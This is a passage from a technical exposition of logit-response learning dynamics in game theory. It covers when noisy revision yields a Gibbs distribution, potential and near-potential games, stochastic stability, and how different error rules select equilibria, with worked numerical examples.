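A dependence on her own action does have an effect. Suppose each player revises when a private clock rings, and the clock rings twice as often on average while she is playing A. Every A player then leaves her action twice as readily, so each A in a profile halves its long-run weight. In the coordination game at β = 1, the probability of (B,B) rises from 81.0% to 92.3%, and each player plays A 5.4% of the time instead of 15%. This is still a Gibbs distribution, but with the tilted potential

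Φ(x) − (log 2)/β × (number of A players in x).

The tilt is 0.69 per A player at β = 1 and shrinks as β grows, so it does not change which profiles survive as the noise vanishes, unless several profiles tie for the highest potential.

Let rᵢ(x) be the rate at which player i revises at profile x. When player i's switch takes the profile from x to y, the ratio of the switch's rate to that of its reversal gains a factor rᵢ(x)/rᵢ(y). The process is therefore reversible if and only if the game with payoffs βᵢuᵢ(x) − log rᵢ(x) has an exact potential. A lower revision rate at a profile has the same effect as a higher payoff for staying there.

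The rule also covers rates that depend on everyone's actions. For example, people plausibly reconsider more often when things are going badly. If both players revise twice as often when they are mismatched, log r is the same for both, so it is a common interest. The process stays reversible, and mismatches fall from 8.1% to 4.2%. If only player 1 does this, the influence is no longer mutual. One direction round the loop of four profiles becomes four times as likely as the other, and the stationary distribution no longer has the Gibbs form.

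### Shocks that last

Suppose that the shocks represent lasting tastes, so each player draws one for each action at the start and keeps it. Each shock is then simply part of the payoff. If player i's shock to action a is εᵢ(a), the game has the exact potential

Φ(x) + Σᵢ εᵢ(xᵢ).

Every revision is a best response to fixed payoffs, so it can only raise this perturbed potential. Play soon settles permanently at a local maximum, a profile from which no player wants to switch alone.

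In the coordination game at β = 1, a player's lasting shocks make her one of three types. Whatever the other player does, she plays A with probability 0.047 and B with probability 0.269. Otherwise she matches the other player. The table shows that the final profile depends on where play began. Its third row gives the profile that maximises the perturbed potential over all four profiles.

| Outcome at β = 1 | (A,A) | Mismatched | (B,B) |
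|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting shocks, starting at (A,A) | 53.4% | 2.6% | 44.0% |
| Lasting shocks, starting at (B,B) | 6.7% | 2.6% | 90.7% |
| Highest perturbed potential | 19.4% | 2.6% | 78.1% |
| Gibbs distribution | 11.0% | 8.1% | 81.0% |

Even if players found the best profile instead of stopping at the nearest local maximum, they would not be drawing from the Gibbs distribution, because the profiles' totals are not independent. For example, (A,A) and (A,B) both include player 1's shock to A. The red bus/blue bus problem also arises because the alternatives' shocks are correlated.

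Drawing from the Gibbs distribution in a single step requires a separate Gumbel shock for each action profile, as in the sampling method that Balog and colleagues describe, often called perturb-and-maximise. That takes four shocks in the coordination game but more than a million for twenty players with two actions each. Using one shock per player and action requires far fewer shocks in large games but only approximates the Gibbs distribution. In the coordination game, this approximation produces mismatches too rarely and (A,A) too often. Logit dynamics is exact in the long run because the players keep drawing new shocks.

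A person can have both lasting and momentary shocks, such as a stable liking for hares and attention that varies from day to day. Given everyone's stable tastes, play follows the Gibbs distribution for the potential with those tastes added, just as Blume and Durlauf add fixed private preferences to their potential. But data pooled from many pairs with different tastes would follow a mixture of Gibbs distributions, which generally differs from the Gibbs distribution of the game without tastes.

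### Limited options and unknown payoffs

A robot on a grid can move only to a neighbouring square, so the actions available to it depend on its current one. It might seem harmless to apply the logit rule to whatever is available. Shamma (2010), in *Learning Dynamics and Equilibrium Selection*, gives an example where this selects the wrong profile. Two players always receive the same payoff, so the payoff is itself the potential:

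| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| **D** | 10 | −10 | −10 |

The row player can always choose either row, but the column player cannot switch directly between L and R. If both could choose freely at β = 1, they would follow the Gibbs distribution, spending 73% of their time at (D,L) and 27% at (U,R). With the restriction, they spend 99.9% of their time at (U,R), and a higher β increases the discrepancy.

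To get from (U,R) to (D,L), the column player must first accept a loss of 9 by moving to M. At M she compares all three columns, so moving on to L means passing up the 9 available at R a second time. Shamma puts the total loss at 18, against 9 with free choice, while the trip from (D,L) to (U,R) has a total loss of 10 in both cases. The logit denominator covers three actions when she moves from M to L but only two when she moves back, so the denominators no longer cancel as the proof requires, and the process is not even reversible.

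Binary log-linear learning solves this problem. The selected player picks one available action at random and applies the logit rule to only that action and her current one. A switch and its reversal then involve the same two actions, so the denominators of their logit probabilities are equal again. The slides *Game Theoretic Learning for Distributed Autonomous Systems* credit Arslan, Marden and Shamma with showing in 2007 that, when all actions are always available, the stationary distribution is the same as under full logit choice. The player also needs to evaluate only two actions at each revision.

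If some actions offer more options than others, a small distortion remains. From L, the column player considers M half the time, but from M she considers L only a third of the time. If every allowed move is also allowed in reverse, then by detailed balance each profile's Gibbs weight is multiplied by the number of options each player has there. In the example, L and R offer two options each, so (D,L) and (U,R) return to 73% and 27%. The extra factors do not grow with β, so only potential maximisers keep positive probability as the noise vanishes, which agrees with the result Shamma reports.

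Network formation has the same structure. A person who could link to any of 19 others has more than 500,000 possible sets of links, so she more plausibly reconsiders one link at a time. Betancourt (2025), in *The Strength of Local Structures in Decentralized Network Formation*, proves that the Gibbs result and its converse hold for such a process.

Players may also not know what they would have earned from actions they did not take. In the payoff-based version that Shamma describes, each player records a baseline action and its payoff. She usually plays the baseline, but with a small probability she tries a random action instead. She then compares the new payoff with the recorded one and uses the logit rule to decide whether to adopt the new action as her baseline. If two players experiment in the same step, each player's payoff reflects both changes, so experiments must be rare for the comparison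 to be informative.

Marden and Shamma (2012), in *Revisiting log-linear learning*, treat all these variations together, including versions where many players update at once. They point out that calculating the stationary distribution explicitly requires a highly structured environment. They relax that structure, giving up the explicit calculation but keeping the guarantee that only potential maximisers are stochastically stable. This guarantee is enough for an engineer who wants robots to find a good configuration and can set the noise level low. An economist who wants to predict how often people make mistakes at a moderate noise level needs the full distribution.

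### Mistaken views of the neighbours

So far the players have seen each other's actions correctly. *Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks* studies agents on a network who earn a payoff for each neighbour whose action they match, but learn those actions through unreliable messages. In one version, each message is wrong with probability p.

The effect of message errors depends on how agents use the messages. If agents know the error rate p and respond to the average payoff over possible messages, the errors multiply every payoff difference by 1 − 2p, so the process has the Gibbs distribution with β(1 − 2p) in place of β. With 10% errors, agents with β = 2 behave exactly like agents with perfect information and β = 1.6. If messages are lost instead of garbled, the factor is one minus the probability of loss.

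If agents instead treat a single round of messages as the truth, the process is generally not reversible. An example is three agents in a row, with a payoff of 1 per match, β = 2 and p = 0.1. Averaged over message errors, a switch by the middle agent changes an end agent's log-odds by 2.83. When the end agents agree, a switch by one of them changes the middle agent's log-odds by only 2.05. Neighbours therefore influence each other unequally, although the payoffs are symmetric. This happens because the logit curve flattens out for large payoff differences, so averaging the messages before applying the logit rule gives a different result from averaging the choices afterwards. At low β the curve is nearly straight and the two results are almost the same.

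In simulations with 100 agents on a ring, a grid, a random network and a star, the two methods achieved about the same average potential at β = 0.5. At β = 2, agents who responded to average payoffs coordinated better on every network. An agent who doesn't know the error rate can approximate this by asking each neighbour several times and using the share of replies for each action. About five to ten messages per neighbour gave most of the improvement.

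Links may differ in reliability, and the Gibbs potential then gives less weight to the less reliable ones. But each link must be equally reliable in both directions. If i hears j clearly and j barely hears i, then j's action affects i's choice more than i's affects j's, and play has no Gibbs distribution even when agents respond to average payoffs.

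## Long-run play in games without an exact potential

In a game without an exact potential, one-at-a-time logit revision with a common β still has exactly one stationary distribution, but it violates detailed balance at every β above zero. Some switches therefore happen more often than their reversals, even after the profile probabilities have stopped changing.

### Circulation in matching pennies

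In matching pennies, the loser always gains 2 by switching, so play tends to cycle through the four profiles in one direction. Each profile still has a stationary probability of 1/4 at every β.

The flow from a profile to the next one in that direction is

1/4 × 1/2 × 1/(1 + exp(−2β)),

which is the probability of being at the profile, times the probability that the loser gets to revise, times the logit probability that the loser switches. The reverse flow has exp(2β) in place of exp(−2β). Subtracting one from the other gives a net flow of

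(1/8) × (exp(2β) − 1)/(exp(2β) + 1).

This is zero at β = 0, 0.095 at β = 1, and close to 1/8 when β is large. At β = 1 the players complete one net lap of the four profiles about every 10.5 revisions.

The uniform distribution is also the Gibbs distribution of a constant potential, so an observer who only counted how often each profile occurred could not distinguish these players from players who toss fair coins. Any distribution π that gives every profile a positive probability has the form exp(βΦ)/Z if we define Φ as (1/β) log π. The Gibbs formula is informative in potential games because Φ comes directly from the payoffs and stays the same when β changes.

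### A sum over trees

A general formula for the stationary distribution does exist. Choose a profile x and draw one arrow out of every other profile, each along a possible transition, so that following the arrows from anywhere leads to x. Such a set of arrows is a spanning tree rooted at x. Multiply the transition probabilities along its arrows, and let w(x) be the sum of these products over all spanning trees rooted at x. Then

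π(x) = w(x) / Σ_y w(y).

Candogan and colleagues use this result, known as the Markov chain tree theorem, to study logit revision.

For an example, let the two hunters of the coordination game also play matching pennies for a stake of 0.25. Player 2 pays player 1 0.25 when their actions match, and player 1 pays player 2 0.25 when they don't. Player 1's gain from any switch that produces a match rises by 0.5, as does player 2's gain from any switch that produces a mismatch. The gains round the loop from (A,A) through (A,B), (B,B) and (B,A) are now −0.5, 3.5, −2.5 and 1.5. They add up to 2, so the game has no exact potential. The profiles form a square, and each has four trees, one for each side of the square that a tree can leave out. Adding them up at β = 1 gives these probabilities:

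| Profile | Without the bet | With the bet |
|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 11.0% | 11.5% |
| (A,B) | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| (B,A) | 4.0% | 4.7% |
| (B,B) | 81.0% | 79.7% |

Play also circulates, but slowly, with a net flow of 0.009 per revision.

With an exact potential, the sum over trees simplifies. Reversing the arrows on the path from y to x turns a tree rooted at x into a tree rooted at y and multiplies its weight by exp(β × the total gain along the path from x to y). In a potential game that gain is Φ(y) − Φ(x) whichever path the tree contains, so every tree gives the same ratio, and the sums have that ratio too. Without a potential, the ratio varies from tree to tree, and the sums usually don't simplify. When each player has two actions, there are 384 trees per profile with three players, about 42 million with four, and about 2 × 10¹⁹ with five. Solving the linear equations for π is much quicker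 than summing over trees, so the formula is mainly useful in proofs.

### Ordinal and best-response potentials

The bet changes the size of the players' gains but not their signs, so Φ is still an ordinal potential, a function that rises when a player switches if and only if that player's payoff rises. A function is a best-response potential if, given what the others are doing, the actions that maximise it are exactly the player's best responses. Matching pennies has neither kind of potential because its best responses form a cycle.

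Logit choice depends on the size of gains, so neither function determines the stationary distribution. They could still be informative about the limit of vanishing noise, where players almost always choose best responses. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*, characterised the stochastically stable profiles of any finite game, under any rule for who revises when. When β is large, a player chooses an action that pays D less than the best one with probability of order exp(−βD). The waste of that choice is D, and the waste of a tree is the total over all its arrows, counting every player who revises. A tree's weight is of order exp(−β × total waste), so the trees with the least waste dominate the sum, and their roots are the stochastically stable profiles.

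In an exact potential game with one revision at a time, this criterion picks out the profiles with the highest potential. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer showed that it can fail to do so as soon as the potential is merely weighted, meaning that each player's gain is a fixed multiple of the change in Φ. A small game illustrates how:

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
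| **Player 1 plays B** | 0, 0 | 1, 10 |

Suppose a two-player game has a weighted potential of 8 at (A,A), 6 at (A,B), 0 at (B,A) and 10 at (B,B). When player 2 switches actions, their payoff changes by as much as the potential; when player 1 switches, theirs changes by a quarter as much. The potential is highest at (B,B), where player 2 would lose 10 by switching. But player 1 would lose only 1, and player 2 could then follow to A without loss. Either player would lose 2 by leaving (A,A). The least wasteful tree rooted at (A,A) therefore has a waste of 1, against 2 for (B,B), so (A,A) is stochastically stable. At β = 3, the players spend 90% of their time at (A,A) and 9% at (B,B).

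With a still weaker kind of potential, play may not even concentrate on Nash equilibria. In *Priority Coordination Games*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) study road users who announce priority levels at a junction without traffic lights. In their smallest case, two drivers each announce low or high. The driver with the higher level goes first, and driver 1 goes first if they tie. Waiting lowers a driver's payoff by 1. Every profitable switch is from low to high, but not every switch from low to high is profitable, so the number of high announcements is a generalised ordinal potential.

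The equilibria are (high, high) and (high, low). At (high, high), driver 2 has to wait whatever she announces, so she may drop to low. Driver 1 would then go first either way and may drop as well. From (low, low), driver 2 gains by announcing high, and driver 1 then gains by doing the same, which returns them to (high, high). No move in this cycle lowers the payoff of the driver who makes it. As β grows, the stationary distribution approaches 50% for (high, high), 30% for (high, low) and 10% for each of the other two profiles. The drivers are therefore out of equilibrium a fifth of the time even with vanishing noise.

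Best-response potentials rule out such loops, since no loop of best responses can then contain a strict improvement. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer proved that in games with a best-response potential, the stochastically stable profiles are Nash equilibria. When several players can revise at once, their theorem needs a condition on ties that the original statement omitted. The theorem holds if every pure equilibrium is strict and each player sometimes revises alone. Suppose two housemates each get 1 if at least one of them cooks, and 0 otherwise. When both are cooking, each is indifferent about stopping, so if they revise together, both may stop. If they revise jointly one time in ten, neither cooks 0.9% of the time, however precise their choices are.

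In *Robust stochastic stability*, Alós-Ferrer and Netzer study games where everyone has the same two actions and the same payoffs, and each action becomes more attractive as more of the others take it. They find that logit revision selects the potential maximiser in these games whatever the timing of revisions.

### Local potentials

Stephen Morris and Takashi Ui proposed using inequalities in place of the equations that define a potential. Suppose each player's actions are ordered, like levels of effort. Oyama and Takahashi (2009) set out the definition for this case in *Monotone and local potential maximizers in symmetric 3x3 supermodular games*. A profile x* is a local potential maximiser if some function v has its unique maximum at x* and, whenever a player moves one step towards her action in x*, her gain is at least the change in v times a non-negative weight. The weight may depend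 on the player and the action.

Okada and Tercieux (2012), in *Log-linear dynamics and local potential*, proved that such a profile is stochastically stable under logit revision if the payoffs or the function v are supermodular, which means that higher actions by others make a higher action more attractive. They also give an example in which the result fails without this property. In an earlier version, Okada and Tercieux state the result for constant weights, and one of Oyama and Takahashi's examples makes clear why that matters. Two players each choose an effort of 0, 1 or 2, and each gets:

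| | Other chooses 0 | Other chooses 1 | Other chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effort 0** | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| **Effort 1** | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| **Effort 2** | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The game is supermodular, and both (0,0) and (2,2) are local potential maximisers. For (2,2), a weight of 1 works for every step. A player's gain from a step up equals the change in v in five of the six cases. In the sixth, from 0 to 1 when the other player is at 1, she gains 1 although v falls by 1. The definition allows this because the difference only adds to her incentive to move towards (2,2). Oyama and Takahashi's function for (0,0) needs a weight of 1/3 for the step from 1 to 0 and a weight of 1 for the step from 2 to 1. Logit revision selects (2,2), whose least wasteful tree has a waste of 4, compared with 7 for (0,0) and 9 for (1,1).

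Weights that differ between players cause the same problem, as in the example where player 2 had 10 at stake and player 1 had 1. For games with two players and two actions each, Okada and Tercieux examine a modified revision rule under which a local potential maximiser with positive weights is stochastically stable even when the weights differ.

### Games close to a potential game

Results about vanishing noise identify the most likely profiles but not their probabilities at a given β. If a game nearly has an exact potential, we might expect the Gibbs distribution to approximate its long-run play. Candogan and colleagues define the distance δ between two games as the largest difference in any player's gain from any single switch. Finding the nearest game with an exact potential is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves reliably when the game is small enough to write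 down. Finding the nearest game with a weighted or ordinal potential is a non-convex problem and much harder.

Let Φ be the potential of a game at distance δ, and let m be the number of action profiles. Candogan and colleagues prove that for every profile x,

|π(x) − exp(βΦ(x))/Z| ≤ (exp(2βδ(m − 1)) − 1) / (exp(2βδ(m − 1)) + 1).

The right side is at most βδ(m − 1). This holds because changing gains by up to δ changes each transition probability by a factor of at most exp(2βδ). Every tree has m − 1 arrows, so its weight changes by a factor of at most exp(2βδ(m − 1)).

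For a fixed β the bound goes to zero with δ, so the Gibbs distribution is a good approximation for a game close enough to having a potential. But the bound guarantees a small error only when δ is very small. With the side bet, δ is 0.5 and m is 4, so at β = 1 the bound allows an error of 0.905, while the largest actual error is 0.013. With ten players and two actions each, m is 1,024, and to guarantee an error below 0.1 at β = 1, every gain must be within about 0.0001 of the corresponding gain in the potential game.

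For a fixed δ, the bound approaches 1 as β grows and becomes uninformative. Long-run play can in fact be sensitive to small payoff changes when β is large. In one of Candogan and colleagues' examples, changing a single payoff from θ to −θ makes players who always switch to a better strategy cycle forever instead of settling down, however small θ is. Logit players hardly respond to the change until β is of order 1/θ.

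For vanishing noise, Candogan and colleagues prove that the potential of a stochastically stable profile is within 4δ(m − 1) of the maximum, and that no player can gain more than 4δm by leaving it. In the coordination game, the potential of (A,A) is 2 below that of (B,B), so in a nearby game the first bound rules out (A,A) only if δ is below 1/6.

### The potential part and the harmonic part

A more precise approximation starts by splitting the game into two parts. We can treat each player's gain from a switch as a flow along the line between two profiles. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache et al.) shows that this flow is always the sum of a potential part, made up of the differences of a single function φ, and a harmonic part, in which as much flows into each profile as out of it. Of all flows that come from a potential, the potential part is the closest to the original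 gains in the least-squares sense. *Characterizing the convergence of game dynamics via potentialness* (Bichler, Legacci et al., 2025) uses a decomposition of games to measure how close a game is to having a potential.

With two players and two actions each, the harmonic part of each gain around the loop is the total gain divided by four, and the rest is the potential part. With the side bet the total is 2, so the harmonic part is 0.5 per step, and subtracting it leaves the original coordination game. Matching pennies is entirely harmonic, and every two-by-two game is the sum of an exact potential game and matching pennies at some stake.

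Lin and colleagues show that in larger games built from pairwise interactions, the harmonic part consists of effects in which one player's gain is the other's loss. At a junction, one of two conflicting drivers must always wait, so this part cannot vanish on its own. Charging drivers for announcing a high priority changes only the potential part, but side payments that depend on both drivers' announcements can cancel the harmonic part.

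Lin and colleagues also work out what happens when β is small. For any game in which all players have the same number of actions and are equally likely to revise, they prove that

π(x) is proportional to exp(βφ(x)) × (1 + terms of order β²).

At β = 0 every profile is equally likely. A small β changes the transition probabilities in proportion to the gains. The harmonic part brings as much extra probability into each profile as it takes out, so the distribution shifts only with the potential part, up to terms of order β². The harmonic part instead creates net flows between profiles. If n players have k actions each, the net flow along a switch is β/(n·kⁿ⁺¹) times the harmonic part of the gain from that switch, with an error of the same order. For matching pennies this gives β/8, which is 0.125 at β = 1, compared with an exact value of 0.095.

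The same result holds if some players revise more often than others, but φ must then come from a split that weights each player's gains by how often she revises. Selection probabilities therefore affect long-run play even at first order, although they have no effect on the Gibbs distribution of an exact potential game.

The approximation can fail badly once β times the gains is no longer small. In the game where matching on B pays 1 and 10, the potential part φ is 0 at (A,A), 0.25 at (A,B), −4.25 at (B,A) and 3.5 at (B,B). The table compares the Gibbs distribution for φ with the true long-run distribution.

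| β | True (A,A) | True (B,B) | Approximate (A,A) | Approximate (B,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.2% | 33.5% | 24.4% | 34.6% |
| 0.5 | 32.4% | 43.7% | 12.5% | 71.9% |
| 1 | 48.3% | 38.6% | 2.8% | 93.5% |
| 3 | 90.4% | 9.1% | less than 0.01% | more than 99.9% |

Very noisy players favour (B,B), as the approximation predicts. The order reverses at about β = 0.8, and above that value the approximation gets worse as choices become more precise. No fixed potential could describe this game at every noise level, because under a Gibbs distribution with a fixed Φ the more likely of two profiles is the same at every β.

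Lin and colleagues tested how well their small-β expansion holds at larger β, using an intersection with eight vehicles, three priority levels and 6,561 profiles. They calculated how quickly an observer could tell whether a recording of play was running forwards or backwards, and compared this rate with the expansion's prediction. The ratio of the two was 0.99 at β = 0.1, 0.88 at β = 0.35, 0.42 at β = 1 and 0.03 at β = 8. As β rose, play moved towards the game's three pure-strategy Nash equilibria, but their combined probability levelled off at about 65%.

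## Errors that do not follow the logit rule, and what experiments show

Under logit choice, each extra unit of payoff multiplies the odds of choosing an action by exp(β), however large the payoff difference already is. Other shock distributions relate payoffs to odds differently. The revision process is still reversible under them in some exact potential games, but among rules where players compare all their actions using new shocks each time, only logit keeps it reversible in all of them.

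### Why the log-odds must be linear

Suppose every player has two actions, and all players draw their shocks from the same distributions. Let g(Δ) be the log-odds of choosing an action whose payoff is Δ higher than the other's. Under logit, g(Δ) = βΔ. For other shocks, g can be any function that never decreases.

When a player switches, the probability of the switch divided by that of its reversal is exp(g(her gain)). By Kolmogorov's criterion, revision in a game with two players and two actions each is reversible exactly when the four values of g round the loop of profiles add up to zero. An exact potential makes the gains themselves add up to zero, and any four numbers that add up to zero are the gains in some game with an exact potential. Reversibility in all these games therefore requires

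g(a) + g(b) + g(c) + g(d) = 0 whenever a + b + c + d = 0.

If all four gains are zero, this gives g(0) = 0. The gains a, −a, 0 and 0 then give g(−a) = −g(a), and the gains a, b, −(a + b) and 0 give

g(a + b) = g(a) + g(b).

So g(2) is twice g(1), g(1/2) is half of g(1), and g(Δ) is proportional to Δ whenever Δ is a fraction. Because g never decreases, the same proportionality holds for every other Δ. Hence g(Δ) = βΔ with β = g(1), and the difference between the two shocks must have a logistic distribution.

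Suppose player 1 has a third action while player 2 still has two. Player 2's log-odds are already linear. For loops where player 1 switches between her first two actions, reversibility then requires her log-odds between them to be β times their payoff difference plus a constant, regardless of the third action's payoff. If her shocks are independent and identically distributed, the constant is zero, so she follows the logit rule and, by Yellott's uniqueness theorem, her shocks are Gumbel.

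None of this happens in the coordination game. The gains around its loop are −1, 3, −3 and 1, so the values of g sum to zero whenever g(−Δ) = −g(Δ), which holds for any independent, identically distributed shocks. The process is then reversible, with weight exp(g(1)) on (A,A), exp(g(3)) on (B,B) and 1 on each mismatched profile. The table compares logit at β = 1, normal shocks with the same variance, and a fixed error rate of 10%.

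| Rule | (A,A) | Each mismatched profile | (B,B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 11.0% | 4.0% | 81.0% |
| Normal shocks | 10.2% | 4.2% | 81.4% |
| Fixed error rate | 45% | 5% | 45% |

Logit's special role appears in less symmetric games. Suppose two players always receive the same payoff, which is then also the potential:

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 0 | 1 |
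| **Player 1 plays B** | 3 | 2 |

When the players go from (A,A) through (B,A), (B,B) and (A,B) back to (A,A), the player who switches gains 3, −1, −1 and −1 in turn. With a fixed error rate of 10%, a loss of 3 is as likely as a loss of 1, so the players are 81 times as likely to go round in the opposite direction, with three gains of 1 and then one loss of 3. Normal shocks have the opposite effect because they make one loss of 3 rarer than three losses of 1. With the variance used above, the players are 1.3 times as likely to go round in the first direction as in the opposite one. If the shocks shrink to a fifth of that size, the ratio rises to about 370 million.

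The process can also be irreversible in a symmetric game when the players form a network. In the ring of four hunters, suppose two neighbours both hunt hare, while the first one's other neighbour hunts stag and the second one's hunts hare. The first switches to stag, the second follows, and then they switch back in the same order. The gains from these switches are −2, −2, −2 and 6, so nonlinear log-odds generally make the process irreversible. Blume and Durlauf note that a fixed error rate rules out a Gibbs equilibrium in models of local interaction.

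### The Metropolis rule

So far the player's choice has not depended on her current action. If it can, other rules also lead to the Gibbs distribution. The best known comes from a 1953 paper by Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues on simulating physical systems. Under this rule, the selected player picks one of her other actions at random. She switches to it if its payoff is at least as high as that of her current action, and otherwise switches with probability exp(−β × the loss in payoff).

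A player who considers switching to an action with a higher payoff always switches, and when she considers the reverse switch, she makes it with probability exp(−β × the loss). The ratio of the two probabilities is exp(β × the gain), as under logit, so detailed balance holds with the same Gibbs distribution.

Players switch actions more often than under logit, though. In the coordination game at β = 1, a player selected at (A,A) switches with probability 0.368, compared with 0.269 under logit, and a player selected at a mismatched profile always switches. Visits to each profile are shorter but more frequent, and the players still spend 11.0% of their time at (A,A).

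In *Revision Protocols, Orders of Limits, and Stochastic Stability*, Sandholm describes a family of such rules, which he calls exponential protocols. The rate of switching may depend only on the payoff of the new action, only on the payoff of the current one, on half the difference between them, only on gains, or only on losses. In each case, the rate of a switch divided by the rate of its reversal is exp(gain / noise level). We therefore cannot tell from long-run frequencies alone whether people switch because the alternative is good or because their current outcome is bad.

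Sandholm also considers people who find new actions by copying someone. One committed player for each action never changes, so every action remains available to copy. Players are more likely to come across a popular action, which exactly offsets the larger number of profiles with an even split. The weight of each head count is the exponential of the ratio of its potential to the noise level. In the earlier example, ten people each prefer to match the average of the others. At β = 1, all ten play +1 about as often as exactly five do when people pick actions from a list, but 259 times as often when they copy.

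### Fixed mistake rates and normal shocks

In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately H. Peyton Young, studied populations in which people make mistakes at a fixed rate ε. The log-odds then jump from one constant to another where the payoff difference changes sign. This is a reasonable model of someone who presses the wrong button, but it is less convincing for someone who misjudges the options, since she should notice a large difference more easily.

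Under probit choice, where the shocks are normal, large mistakes become much rarer than under logit as the noise falls, because normal tails are thin. Sandholm compares the rules by an exponent that describes how quickly the probability of a mistake shrinks with the noise. For a mistake that lowers the payoff by d, the exponent is 1 under a fixed error rate, d under logit and d²/4 under probit, in suitable units. When the noise is small, doubling the loss leaves the probability of a mistake unchanged under a fixed rate, roughly squares it under logit, and raises it to roughly the fourth power under probit.

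At moderate noise, logit and probit are hard to tell apart. When the shocks have the same variance under both rules and β = 1, the probability of a mistake that lowers the payoff by 3 is 4.7% under logit and 4.9% under probit. When the shocks are a fifth as large, it is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ under logit and 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ under probit. Data on ordinary choices may therefore fit both rules equally well without determining how likely mistakes are as the noise vanishes.

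### When different rules favour the same equilibrium

For some predictions the difference does not matter. Blume (1994), in *How Noise Matters*, considers a large population in which everyone plays a two-action coordination game against everyone else. He writes the log-odds as βg(Δ) and lets β grow. He calls g skew-symmetric if g(−Δ) = −g(Δ), which means that choices depend on the actions' payoffs and not their names. Logit and a fixed error rate are both skew-symmetric.

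In such a population, each player's gain depends only on how many others play A, so the process is reversible under any skew-symmetric rule. We can compare the all-A and all-B profiles by switching players to A one at a time and adding up g at each switch. In the stag hunt, the advantage of A per opponent rises steadily from −3, when nobody else plays A, to 1, when everyone else does. The values of g at advantages between −1 and 1 cancel in pairs, leaving only those at advantages between −3 and −1. These are negative, so the long-run distribution concentrates on all-B. The same cancellation favours the risk-dominant action in every game of this kind.

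Blume also proves the converse. If g is not skew-symmetric, there is a coordination game in which it selects the equilibrium that is not risk-dominant. Suppose mistakes away from B happen with probability ε but mistakes away from A with probability ε⁴. In a population of N, about 3N/4 mistakes are needed to upset all-B and about N/4 to upset all-A. The probability of upsetting all-B is therefore of order ε^(3N/4), while that of upsetting all-A is only of order ε^N, so the population ends up at all-A, hunting stag. If mistakes away from A were instead a thousand times rarer than mistakes away from B at every noise level, the population would still end up at all-B, as it does with equal error rates, because a constant factor becomes negligible as ε shrinks. According to Blume and Durlauf, Maruta showed in 1996 that skew-symmetry is both necessary and sufficient for the risk-dominant outcome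 to be selected in all these games.

Independent, identically distributed shocks pass this test even if each shock's distribution is asymmetric, because the difference between two of them is symmetrically distributed. As long as arbitrarily large differences are possible, shrinking the shocks selects the risk-dominant action in a sufficiently large population. The result holds even if players follow different skew-symmetric rules with different precisions. It covers only which equilibrium is selected in the limit, and the probabilities at a given noise level still depend on the rule.

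### An example where the rules disagree

The cancellation depends on payoffs that change linearly as more people adopt an action. In Sandholm's example, hunting hare always yields a payoff of 2, while hunting stag yields s × x², where x is the share of the population hunting stag. Blume had used payoff differences of the same shape. The game still has an exact potential, and hunting stag has the higher payoff only if x exceeds √(2/s). The table shows which action each rule selects in a large population as noise vanishes.

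| Value of s | Fixed error rate | Logit | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Hare | Hare | Hare |
| 5.75 | Hare | Hare | Stag |
| 7 | Hare | Stag | Stag |
| 8.5 | Stag | Stag | Stag |

With a fixed error rate, selection depends only on how many people must make a mistake, so stag is selected when the threshold is below one half, which requires s > 8. Under logit, selection also depends on how much each mistake costs. When nearly everyone hunts stag, a deviation costs up to s − 2, whereas a deviation from hare never costs more than 2. This difference favors stag, which logit selects once s > 6. Probit gives even more weight to the largest losses and selects stag once s exceeds about 5.4.

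Sandholm introduces stochastic dominance to find predictions that hold under all noisy best-response rules. One action dominates another if, for every a > 0, its payoff lead exceeds a over at least as large a range of population shares as the other's does. An action is stochastically stable if it keeps positive long-run probability as noise vanishes. It is stable under every noisy best-response rule if and only if it dominates. Here stag dominates when s is at least 8. Between 4 and 8 neither action dominates, so even at s = 5, where all three rules select hare, some other rule selects stag.

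*Building Stable Conventions* (Newton, 2018) recounts Marcin Peski's 2010 result that the risk-dominant convention is stochastically stable on any network, whether error rates are fixed or depend on payoffs. But if the error rate is fixed, other conventions may also be stable. Suppose one hunter is at the centre of a star and the others interact only with her. If she makes a mistake and all the others respond before she revises again, the whole group changes convention. One mistake is enough in either direction, so both conventions are stochastically stable. Under logit, her mistake reduces her payoff by three times as much when everyone hunts hare as when everyone hunts stag. This makes a switch away from hare less likely, so only the hare convention is stochastically stable.

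### Ruling out very costly mistakes

Logit revision eventually visits every profile, including terrible ones, so engineers who use noisy revision to steer robots or other devices may want to rule out some mistakes. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Truncated Noisy Best-Response Algorithms*, propose limiting choice to actions whose payoffs are within a fixed amount w of the best response's. An agent may choose among these actions using the logit rule, a fixed error rate, or any other rule that gives each of them a positive probability.

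In one analysis, two agents choose sets of elements to maximise a common objective with diminishing returns, scaled so that the best profile scores 1. Each agent's payoff is its contribution to the objective, which makes the objective an exact potential. Earlier work showed that every Nash equilibrium of such a game scores at least 1/2. Some noise helps agents escape the worst equilibria, because at least one agent loses little by leaving them.

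Singh and Brown give lower bounds on scores in the sets of profiles where play can end up forever. If such a set contains the best profile, every profile in it scores at least 1/2 − 3w/2. Otherwise, every profile in it scores more than 1/2 − w/2, and at least one scores more than 1/2 + w. With w = 0.1, the lower bounds on every profile's score are 0.35 for the first kind of set and 0.45 for the second. The sets depend only on w, but how agents choose within the window affects how often they visit each profile.

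With truncated errors, a single long-run distribution may no longer exist, or may not be Gibbs. In the coordination game with w = 2, a player can leave (A,A), which loses 1, but cannot leave (B,B), which loses 3. The players therefore eventually reach (B,B) and stay there. In the game where both players get 0, 1, 2 or 3, the same window still allows them to reach every profile. But they can go from 0 to 3 in one switch and cannot go from 3 to 0 in one switch, so detailed balance fails. Truncation therefore suits a designer who mainly wants to avoid disasters, and is less useful to someone who needs to calculate how often each profile occurs.

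### Coordination on a ring of twenty

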